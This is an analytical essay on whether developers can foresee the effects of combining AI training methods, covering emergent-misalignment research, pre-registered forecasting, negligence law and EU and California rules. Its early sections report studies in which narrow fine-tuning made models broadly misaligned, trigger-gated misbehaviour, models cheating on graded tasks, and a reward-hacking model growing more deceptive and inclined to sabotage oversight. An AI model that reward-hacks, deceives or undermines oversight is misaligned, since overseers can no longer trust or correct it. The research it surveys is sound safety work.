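The control experiments make the result look even harder to predict. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code requested for a computer security class caused the problem. An engineer who knew the method and had read the code, but not the requests that came with it, could not have told which model would misbehave. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only after a particular trigger. Its wider misbehaviour also appeared only then, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

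None of this required combining methods. That makes the effects of combinations harder to forecast, because the two-by-two calculation assumes that the developer at least knows what each method does alone.

OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 user requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, then tested it on 44 prompts. Wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every area, while correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on reading the data to find bad examples.

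Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in many of the areas tested. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. This case is more relevant to the bug-finder, because its engineers use rewards and would probably see some reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar result from an Anthropic experiment in August 2026. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, unless a prompt told it that it was being graded.

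### Replications and explanations

Later experiments also found the effect, but it varied a great deal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found it in all four models tested, after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and its severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts from each of three fine-tuned models. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

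Low rates of misaligned answers are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes models fine-tuned on harmless preferences. One trained on aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones (5.88%), and one trained on scatological preferences gave 47 among 1,039 (4.52%). Another team had reported a lower rate, 4.01%, for a model trained on deliberately bad code. Either harmless data can cause misalignment too, or the test picks up something other than misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, reports that the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of prompts, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.

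Reversing the effect has been almost as unpredictable. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fully suppressed the effect by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a rapid recovery at first, but traced it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. With the lengths equalised, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

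The leading explanation is that the model already contains something like a set of characters, learned from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes a villainous one more active. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million internal features and found the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) develops the same idea. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead emphasises the data and how similarly the model already represents different examples before fine-tuning.

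Either explanation would make the effect more predictable if it held up. One encouraging sign is that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning.

### Did the experts see it coming?

Before publishing their results, Betley, Evans and colleagues asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising each outcome on a long list of possible experimental outcomes would be. The list included the real outcomes. According to Evans, quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, the respondents found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the models' hostility to humans and mentions of Hitler. Evans also told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on AI risk, that he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

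The survey is only modest evidence about what experts can foresee. Evans called it "a little survey", and ratings of surprise are much harder to score than probabilities. But it did record what people thought beforehand. After publication, many commentators called the result obvious, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, admitted that he would not have predicted it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Alignment Forecasting*, using more than 5,000 questions that covered 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asked for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given misbehaviour. They held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, to imitate a developer who has seen only weaker models.

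Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a case where the problem appears than to one where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that scored 0.801 by combining four pieces of information: how often the misbehaviour appeared in earlier experiments, how coherently the data push towards it, how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general, and how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

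The forecaster's probabilities were also fairly good. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the problem appeared and 0 if not), was 0.134, where lower is better. The problem appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored 0.17. The forecaster improved on that, but not by enough to rely on it for an irreversible release. When Chen and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of cases with and without the problem, it was wrong about 30% of the time.

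The study covered only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and it measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation. Each question also named the misbehaviour to look for, but the difficulty in 2025 was that hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether training on bad code would make a model express admiration for Hitler.

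### Writing the forecast down first

A developer can test how well it predicts the effects of combining methods by recording forecasts before training. The team first sets the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the threshold for concern. Each forecaster then writes down an 80% interval for every version's score and the probability that the full combination will cross the threshold. Someone outside the team keeps the dated forecasts. Some tests should be unrelated to the model's purpose, because the team would otherwise not notice if a model trained to find bugs also gave dangerous medical advice.

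It helps to forecast the combination's effect twice, once before any training and again after testing the models trained with each method alone. The first forecast tests whether the team can predict the full result from the planned training methods, and the second tests whether it can predict how the methods interact.

In the two-by-two example, suppose one engineer adds percentage points, gives an interval of 20–40% for the combination and puts the chance of crossing the 40% threshold at 10%. A colleague works with odds, gives 35–55% and puts the chance at 70%. The result, 45.6%, crosses the threshold and falls only within the colleague's interval. The Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for the first engineer's probability and 0.09 for the colleague's. The colleague may have been lucky, so the company needs results from several projects. About eight out of ten such intervals should contain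 the true score. If only four do, the team is overconfident and should leave a wider safety margin below its thresholds.

The cost depends mainly on the number of methods. With k methods, each either present or absent, there are 2ᵏ versions. Suppose that training and testing one version costs $3,000 and that the company trains each version three times, as Wang and colleagues did, to separate real effects from luck:

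| Methods | Versions | Cost of three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $36,000 |
| 3 | 8 | $72,000 |
| 5 | 32 | $288,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $9.2 million |

These figures assume one fixed order and one dose of each method. If the order can vary, three methods give 16 versions and five give 326. A small company would probably have to give up on testing every version at four or five methods, and a developer of very large models might struggle to pay for even the four versions in the simplest design.

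The usual compromise is to test the original model, each method alone, every pair, and the complete combination. For ten methods, this takes 57 versions, at about $513,000 in the same example, instead of 1,024. Comparing the complete combination with a forecast based on the pairs would show whether three or more methods together have an unexpected effect, although not which ones. If the company can afford only a few runs, it should include the exact version it plans to release.

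Testing on smaller models is cheaper, but it can make a combination look safer than it would be in a larger model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from added techniques. Testing the full-sized model at intervals during training is a better way to save money. In the *Overtrained* experiments, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

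Testing the combined version also means creating it, so if the upper end of the forecast interval is above the threshold for concern, the company should have its security and monitoring in place before that training run starts.

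## What must a developer foresee under the law?

The law usually holds developers to what a reasonable developer could have anticipated, so a developer can misjudge the effects of combining methods without being legally at fault. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on who should have foreseen it and when, what kind of harm it was, and how likely it looked. Statutes and courts treat these points differently and often leave at least one unsettled.

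### By whom, when, what kind and how likely

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person doing the same work, so the bug-finding company could not defend itself by proving that nobody on its staff had heard of reward hacking. But a reasonable developer knows less than patent law's hypothetical skilled person, who is presumed to have read everything. An obscure paper in a language none of the engineers read could help defeat a patent without being relevant to whether the engineers were careless.

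A court should normally judge a decision by what was foreseeable when it was made and ignore what people learned later. Developers keep making decisions after a release, though, and new information counts towards those. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, discuss a 2013 German judgment about defamatory suggestions in Google's search box. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew about the suggestions, even though its software had produced them more or less by itself.

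The classic authority on what kind of harm must be foreseeable is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Post Office workers took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded, and one boy fell in and was severely burned. The lower courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The Lords disagreed because the workers should have expected that a lamp might burn a child, and it did not matter that the burns happened in an unusual way.

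Almost every accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail, so victims would nearly always lose if they had to show that the defendant could foresee exactly how it would happen. The same precaution also tends to guard against many different accidents. A watchman at the tent would have prevented an ordinary burn as well as the explosion. Likewise, the bug-finding company doesn't have to predict which flaw a criminal will exploit in whose software, since vetting its users would reduce the risk of all such attacks.

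Courts can still disagree about how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let an asbestos-cement lid slip into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby, because the heat had caused a reaction in the lid that nobody knew about at the time. The English Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it considered an eruption different from the splash one might have expected, although either could burn him. Emergent misalignment would raise the same difficulty. If a model trained on insecure code gave someone lethal medical advice, one court might call this "harmful output", which any developer should expect, while another might treat it as a different kind of harm, like the eruption.

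A harm can be foreseeable without being probable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping the bug-finder on the company's servers for a year would cost $300,000 in lost business, and would cut the chance of a $40 million attack from 3% to 1%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $40 million, or $800,000, so it would be careless to omit it, even though an attack was unlikely either way. Courts treat the formula as a guide to reasoning, and the probability is the number that developers find hardest to estimate for a new combination.

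### Foreseeable misuse in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to foresee misuse. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of this misuse as well as of normal use. If the bug-finder counted as high-risk, the company would have to consider that customers might use it on someone else's website and that other software might give it targets. These duties start only in late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation.

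Foresight plays a different role in Article 3(23), which defines "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The definition therefore depends on what the provider wrote in that initial assessment, regardless of what a reasonable person might have expected. CERRE points out that providers can choose to do more work on a broad initial assessment so that fewer later changes require a new one.

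CERRE also gives an example in which foreseeing each change separately is not enough. A hospital uses several AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, another uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The other two systems have not changed, but they were tested on the old estimates and may now perform worse. The risk to patients can rise without a substantial modification to any of the systems.

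Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning products that people can use, whereas a set of weights is only a model. A general-purpose model also has no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a different set of duties, and the EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The relevant part is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the code agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others will build the model into and how much computing power will be available when it runs. They also have to test the model with the same skill as the people likely to misuse it, and with the tools they plan or are considering for it.

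Before release, signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would make that explanation no longer hold. For a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly, one obvious condition would be someone training it to use a debugger. If a developer can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it has to act before going ahead, for instance by restricting the release.

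The code lets a developer skip independent testing if a model is about as safe as an earlier one. Among other things, the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for harm to arise. This condition could reward developers that don't look very hard, since they will find it easier to say they foresee none. The code reduces this problem by also requiring that the new model score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

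The drafters assumed that these commitments would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The bug-finding company is almost certainly not among them.

### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to serious harm. The harm must come from a single incident and consist of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In addition, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

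- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material", or specify who should have been able to foresee the risk. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the bug-finder is probably exempt. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which could require another law.

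Even a frontier model with the bug-finder's skills could cause a great deal of foreseeable harm that does not meet the definition. If a criminal closely directs the model throughout an attack, the attack arguably has meaningful human oversight. The provision on weapons does not mention software. A thousand separate break-ins costing $2 million each would cause $2 billion in damage, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

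The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A third exclusion covers information the model outputs if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists this third exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opposition.

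This exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, so a developer cannot rely on it merely because every training method came from a published paper. It does not cover a model's actions, such as breaking into a server. Nor does it apply merely because a competitor's model gives the same answer. The least clear phrase is "substantially similar form", because a novice could follow one well-organised answer but not fifty scattered papers that contain the same facts.

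### The mousepox experiment

The best-known argument about whether scientists should have foreseen a dangerous result concerns an experiment published in 2001. Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations used known techniques to modify mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. The modified virus killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same with smallpox. Some of the researchers said the result completely surprised them. Critics replied that earlier studies, including some by members of the team or their former colleagues, had suggested it could happen.

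Both accounts could be true, because they may refer to different people and different descriptions of the result. A specialist who had compared the earlier studies might have expected a more dangerous virus, while a team working on mouse control might never have had a reason to compare them. The critics were right to rely on studies that predated the experiment, but they already knew the result when they chose them. It would have been more convincing to give other virologists the experimental plan and the literature, and ask them to predict the result before anyone knew it.

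According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. Once a surprising result is published, later teams can foresee it. A team that fine-tunes a model on insecure code now has much less excuse for being surprised by the outcome than the first team did.

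The United States used to have a formal test for dual-use research, meaning research with beneficial aims whose results other people could misuse. The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* quotes the test. The test covered research that, based on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Foreseeability therefore depended on what was known at the time, and only direct misapplication counted, but "reasonably anticipated" left plenty of room for disagreement about likelihood. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, complained that the dual-use category did not clearly mark out which research needed extra scrutiny.

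The policy containing this test is no longer in force. The government issued it in May 2024 to take effect a year later, then "quickly rescinded" it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). A policy of 28 July 2026 replaced it (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and adds independent review for other risky projects (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The White House will also convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

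*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift in what triggers review, from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. This makes it harder to escape review by working on something unlisted. But reviewers still have to judge in advance what a project might lead to, which is what the mousepox team and its critics disagreed about.

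### Who pays when someone modifies a model?

If a modified model hurts someone, the victim may seek compensation from the company that modified it, the original developer, or both. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. The directive applies to death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. National negligence law covers much of the rest.

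Hacker and Holweg propose using one test of substantial modification for both the directive and the AI Act, so that a company that takes on a provider's duties would also take on a manufacturer's liability. They would supplement compute thresholds, such as the EU's proposed one-third rule, with "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong, because emergent misalignment shows that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The bug-finder's three training runs would probably be far too small to reach any compute threshold, but even a brief scan would reveal that the model can attack software. The proposal extends rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose models by analogy, and Hacker and Holweg accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that is right.

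One proposal for dividing liability is to test the original and modified models for the harmful output. If the original model does not produce it at a statistically significant rate, the company that modified the model would be liable. If it does, the original developer would be liable. If both contributed, the victim may be able to claim the full amount from either.

This works well for a single modification but less well for a combination. Suppose the bug-finder's three kinds of training came from three different companies. The original model solves 4 exercises, and training on write-ups of old flaws raises this to 9. With only the other two kinds of training the model solves 20, and with all three it solves 41. The write-ups therefore account for 5 exercises if the company that supplied them went first and 21 if it went last, although the final model performs the same either way. Comparing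 the model before and after each company's training cannot fairly divide the effect of the interaction among the companies. Joint liability at least protects the victim, who can leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

The original developer may also be liable if it should have expected the modification. Hacker and Holweg think developers should generally not have to pay for risks that arise only from how others use a model, except in some cases, such as foreseeable misuse. They cite *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which an Ohio court accepted in 1995 that a product can be defective if it isn't designed to guard against a foreseeable misuse. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that some people will train away its refusals. It is less clear what design would prevent this, and a court might decide that a warning was enough.

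### An attack on hospitals

Suppose the company publishes the bug-finder's weights in March. A criminal gang downloads them, fine-tunes the model on recorded sales calls, and uses it to trick a help desk into granting access and then exploit a flaw in hospital scheduling software. In September, 30 hospitals have to postpone operations, and a patient dies.

The test is what a reasonable developer of security models would have foreseen in March. Such a developer would have known that criminals download useful tools and that anyone can train an open-weight model further. The company also knew by then that its model solved 41 exercises. In May, a university published a paper showing that training such models on sales calls makes them much better at deception. The paper came too late to count against the decision to publish the model, but it matters to whether the company should have warned hospitals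 in June.

The kind of harm was a break-in through a software flaw, which is what the model had learned to do. The sales calls were part of the exact course of events, as the explosion in the manhole was. The patient's death is harder to classify, though it was probably foreseeable if the exercises resembled hospital software. Likelihood is the hardest part. In March, the company's engineers had estimated a 3% chance of a serious attack within a year.

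After the attack, the engineers' 3% estimate will look absurdly low, but it may have been right. If 100 companies made similar releases, each with a true 3% chance of an attack, about three would suffer one and end up in court. The judge would see a disaster preceded by clear warning signs, but not the other 97 companies that had the same signs and no disaster. Even if the engineers were right about the probability, the company could still have been careless, because a 3% chance of a very large loss can justify an expensive precaution.

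Hindsight can also change how people read the evidence. After an attack on a hospital, an earlier email in which a team member asked "could someone use this on a hospital?" looks damning, but less so if that was one of 50 worries the team listed that afternoon, including attacks on dams and dating sites. A court would have to know how seriously the team took each worry at the time, and what dealing with it would have required.

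The distortion can also favour the developer. The company might argue that nobody could have predicted the sales calls, which is true but concerns only the exact course of events. Another company might release a model with a 30% chance of causing an attack and look prudent a year later because no attack happened.

Dated forecasts help with this, although a lawyer may advise against writing down a number that could become evidence in court. Without a dated forecast, the engineers will have to testify from memory about what they believed before the attack. An expert witness could also give independent engineers the company's file as it stood in March, mixed in with files from releases that ended well. The engineers would then estimate the risk of each release without being told which one led to the attack.

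## When does fine-tuning require a new risk assessment?

A risk assessment describes a model as it was on the day of testing, but developers usually keep training it afterwards. If the bug-finding company assessed its model in March, it may well have added more write-ups by May and a better debugger by June. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so regulators and developers use triggers, which are conditions that require someone to look at the risk again. Some triggers depend on how much computing power went into the change, and others on what the model can do afterwards. The choice between them matters a great deal for combinations, because fine-tuning can change a model a lot with little computing power.

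### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act acknowledges that someone else (a "downstream modifier") may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), this happens only if the modifier significantly changes what the model can do, how general it is or how much systemic risk it poses. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

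Because a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative threshold based on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original developer used 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 3×10²² FLOP has used 0.1% of the original compute and would need over 300 times as much to reach the threshold. The calculation is the same whether the fine-tuning teaches the model to write poetry or to attack power stations.

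The Commission's rough formula for the training compute of large language models shows how high the threshold is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out in a comparison of the two runs. The rule then depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If the model in the example has 100 billion parameters, its original training used 50 trillion tokens, and the modifier would need about 17 trillion to exceed the threshold. The fine-tuning run used 50 billion. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would total only 3 million tokens, assuming 500 tokens each.

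The European Commission chose compute partly because a modifier can estimate it before training starts, without running any tests. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who work on large models, since training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly. That may well be right, but we can infer very little from that about modifications below the threshold. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It also accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

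Summaries of the guidelines give different impressions of whether a small modification could still make someone a provider. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the threshold of one-third of the original compute as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed that threshold.

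The guidelines support CMS's reading, because the Commission calls the threshold indicative and says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. But neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines. In practice, the bug-finding company can probably rely on the FAQ's reassurance, even though a jump from 4 exercises to 41 is a significant change in capability by ordinary standards.

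The guidelines give a fallback threshold for modifiers who neither know nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used. It is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these fallback figures as if they were the general thresholds. A reader of the overview would think that modifying the 3×10²⁵ FLOP model with 5×10²⁴ FLOP makes someone a provider. Under the guidelines, it does so only if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure.

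### What counts as compute

Two combinations of methods can produce similar results but have very different compute totals under the Commission's counting rules. For a model with systemic risk, the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, even if the developer discards most of it. A team that has a model write 100 worked answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. If the team merges several models' weights, the compute used to train them also counts.

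Distillation gets more lenient treatment. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count, and neither does the compute used to train a reward model (a grader for reinforcement learning). A small student model could therefore acquire much of the skill of a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, while its developer counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers and train on them.

The guidelines also don't address models that several companies modify in turn. If three companies each add training worth 20% of the original compute, the final model has had 60% more training than the original, but none of the companies has crossed the threshold.

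### When the original developer does the fine-tuning

The one-third rule applies only to downstream modifiers. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the original developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, stresses that the developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model.

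The developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce the risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. A fine-tuning run by the original developer can therefore require new risk work even if it uses only 0.1% of the original compute, whereas the same run by an outsider would normally create no provider duties.

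It is sometimes debatable who did the fine-tuning, for example when a customer supplies the training data through an interface but the developer keeps the resulting weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The developer's own fine-tuning also adds to the model's total compute. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. If a developer trains a model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 2×10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

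Summaries also differ on what a downstream modifier must do after becoming a provider. According to the FAQ, the duties are limited to documenting the modification and the new training data. For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines require the same documentation, plus a copyright policy for the new data and an EU representative if the modifier is based elsewhere. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights.

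| Who makes the change | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Same model, so the developer keeps its documents up to date | Same model, and risk assessment continues throughout its life |
| Downstream modifier, no significant change | No provider duties | No provider duties |
| Downstream modifier, significant change (usually over one-third of the compute) | Provider duties limited to the modification | Full duties, including risk assessment |

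The Commission justifies the full duties by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is reasonable for a change like removing refusals, but much less convincing for emergent misalignment, where a tiny dataset had effects that surprised the specialists who were asked about them.

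### Measuring the change directly

Instead of counting compute, one can test the model before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, sets out several ways to do this. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position. It sets no threshold for a "new" model, because the researchers consider that a choice for policymakers.

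Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers give each model tasks of known difficulty and estimate how hard a task it can handle in each of four broad cognitive domains. The result is a list of four numbers for the original model and four for the modified one. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the difference with the L1 distance, which is the sum of the changes, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

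L1 = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

They also consider the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest single change. These two measures can rank the same modifications in opposite orders:

| Changes in the four domains | L1 distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, 0, 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

With an L1 threshold of 1.5, only the model that improved a little at everything would count as new. The model that improved sharply in one domain would not, although its result is more worrying if that domain includes something like planning an attack. With a threshold of 1 on the largest single change, only the second model would count as new.

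Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 distance partly because it adds up over a series of modifications. If a developer raises one capability by 0.4 three times, the model ends up at a distance of 1.2 from the original. This makes it harder to hide a large change by splitting it up, provided that someone keeps comparing the model with the original. The steps add up to the total distance only if later ones don't reverse earlier ones. If a capability rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.5, the steps sum to 1, but the distance from the original is zero.

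They also acknowledge that capability profiles suit a regulator who wants to detect broad changes, but not one who cares about improvement on a few specific tasks. That fits their question, since the law defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different things. But a release decision may depend only on those few tasks, and the bug-finder could easily have almost the same four-number profile as the model it came from. A developer could use both measures and add separate scores for skills such as exploiting software flaws, so that a large gain in any one skill would require a new assessment whatever the total.

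A capability profile also leaves out propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave that to future work. Without one, a model that became deceptive after fine-tuning could count as unchanged.

### Comparing answers one by one

A more detailed method looks at individual answers. Two models can get the same score on a test by answering different questions correctly. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, measures how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

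CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Testers average this over all the questions. If every question has m options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

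A CAPA of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, 0 means they agree about as often as two independent models with the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and both models always give their chosen option a probability of 1. The original model gets the first 70 questions right, and the modified model gets the last 70 right, so they agree on only 40. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.40 − 0.52)/0.48 = −0.25. The models behave very differently even though their total scores are identical, and their capability profiles could be identical too if they did equally well at each level of difficulty.

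CAPA can also stay high when a capability improves sharply. Suppose the original model answers 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly but gets the 20 hardest wrong. Fine-tuning corrects those 20 answers and changes no others. The two models still agree on 980 answers, and CAPA is about 0.88. A regulator who saw only that figure might conclude that little had changed, even though the modified model can now answer the hardest questions in the test.

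CAPA will therefore be more sensitive to relevant changes if a developer applies it to a small set of questions about one dangerous subject. But it was designed for multiple-choice tests, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the extension for other kinds of questions. The bug-finder's exercises require working attacks, so simply counting successes is more informative.

### Can anyone guarantee a limit in advance?

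Testing a model thoroughly after every modification takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered quicker proxies. These include the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the "strength" of the change, such as how many parameters it altered and by how much. The one-third rule is one such proxy.

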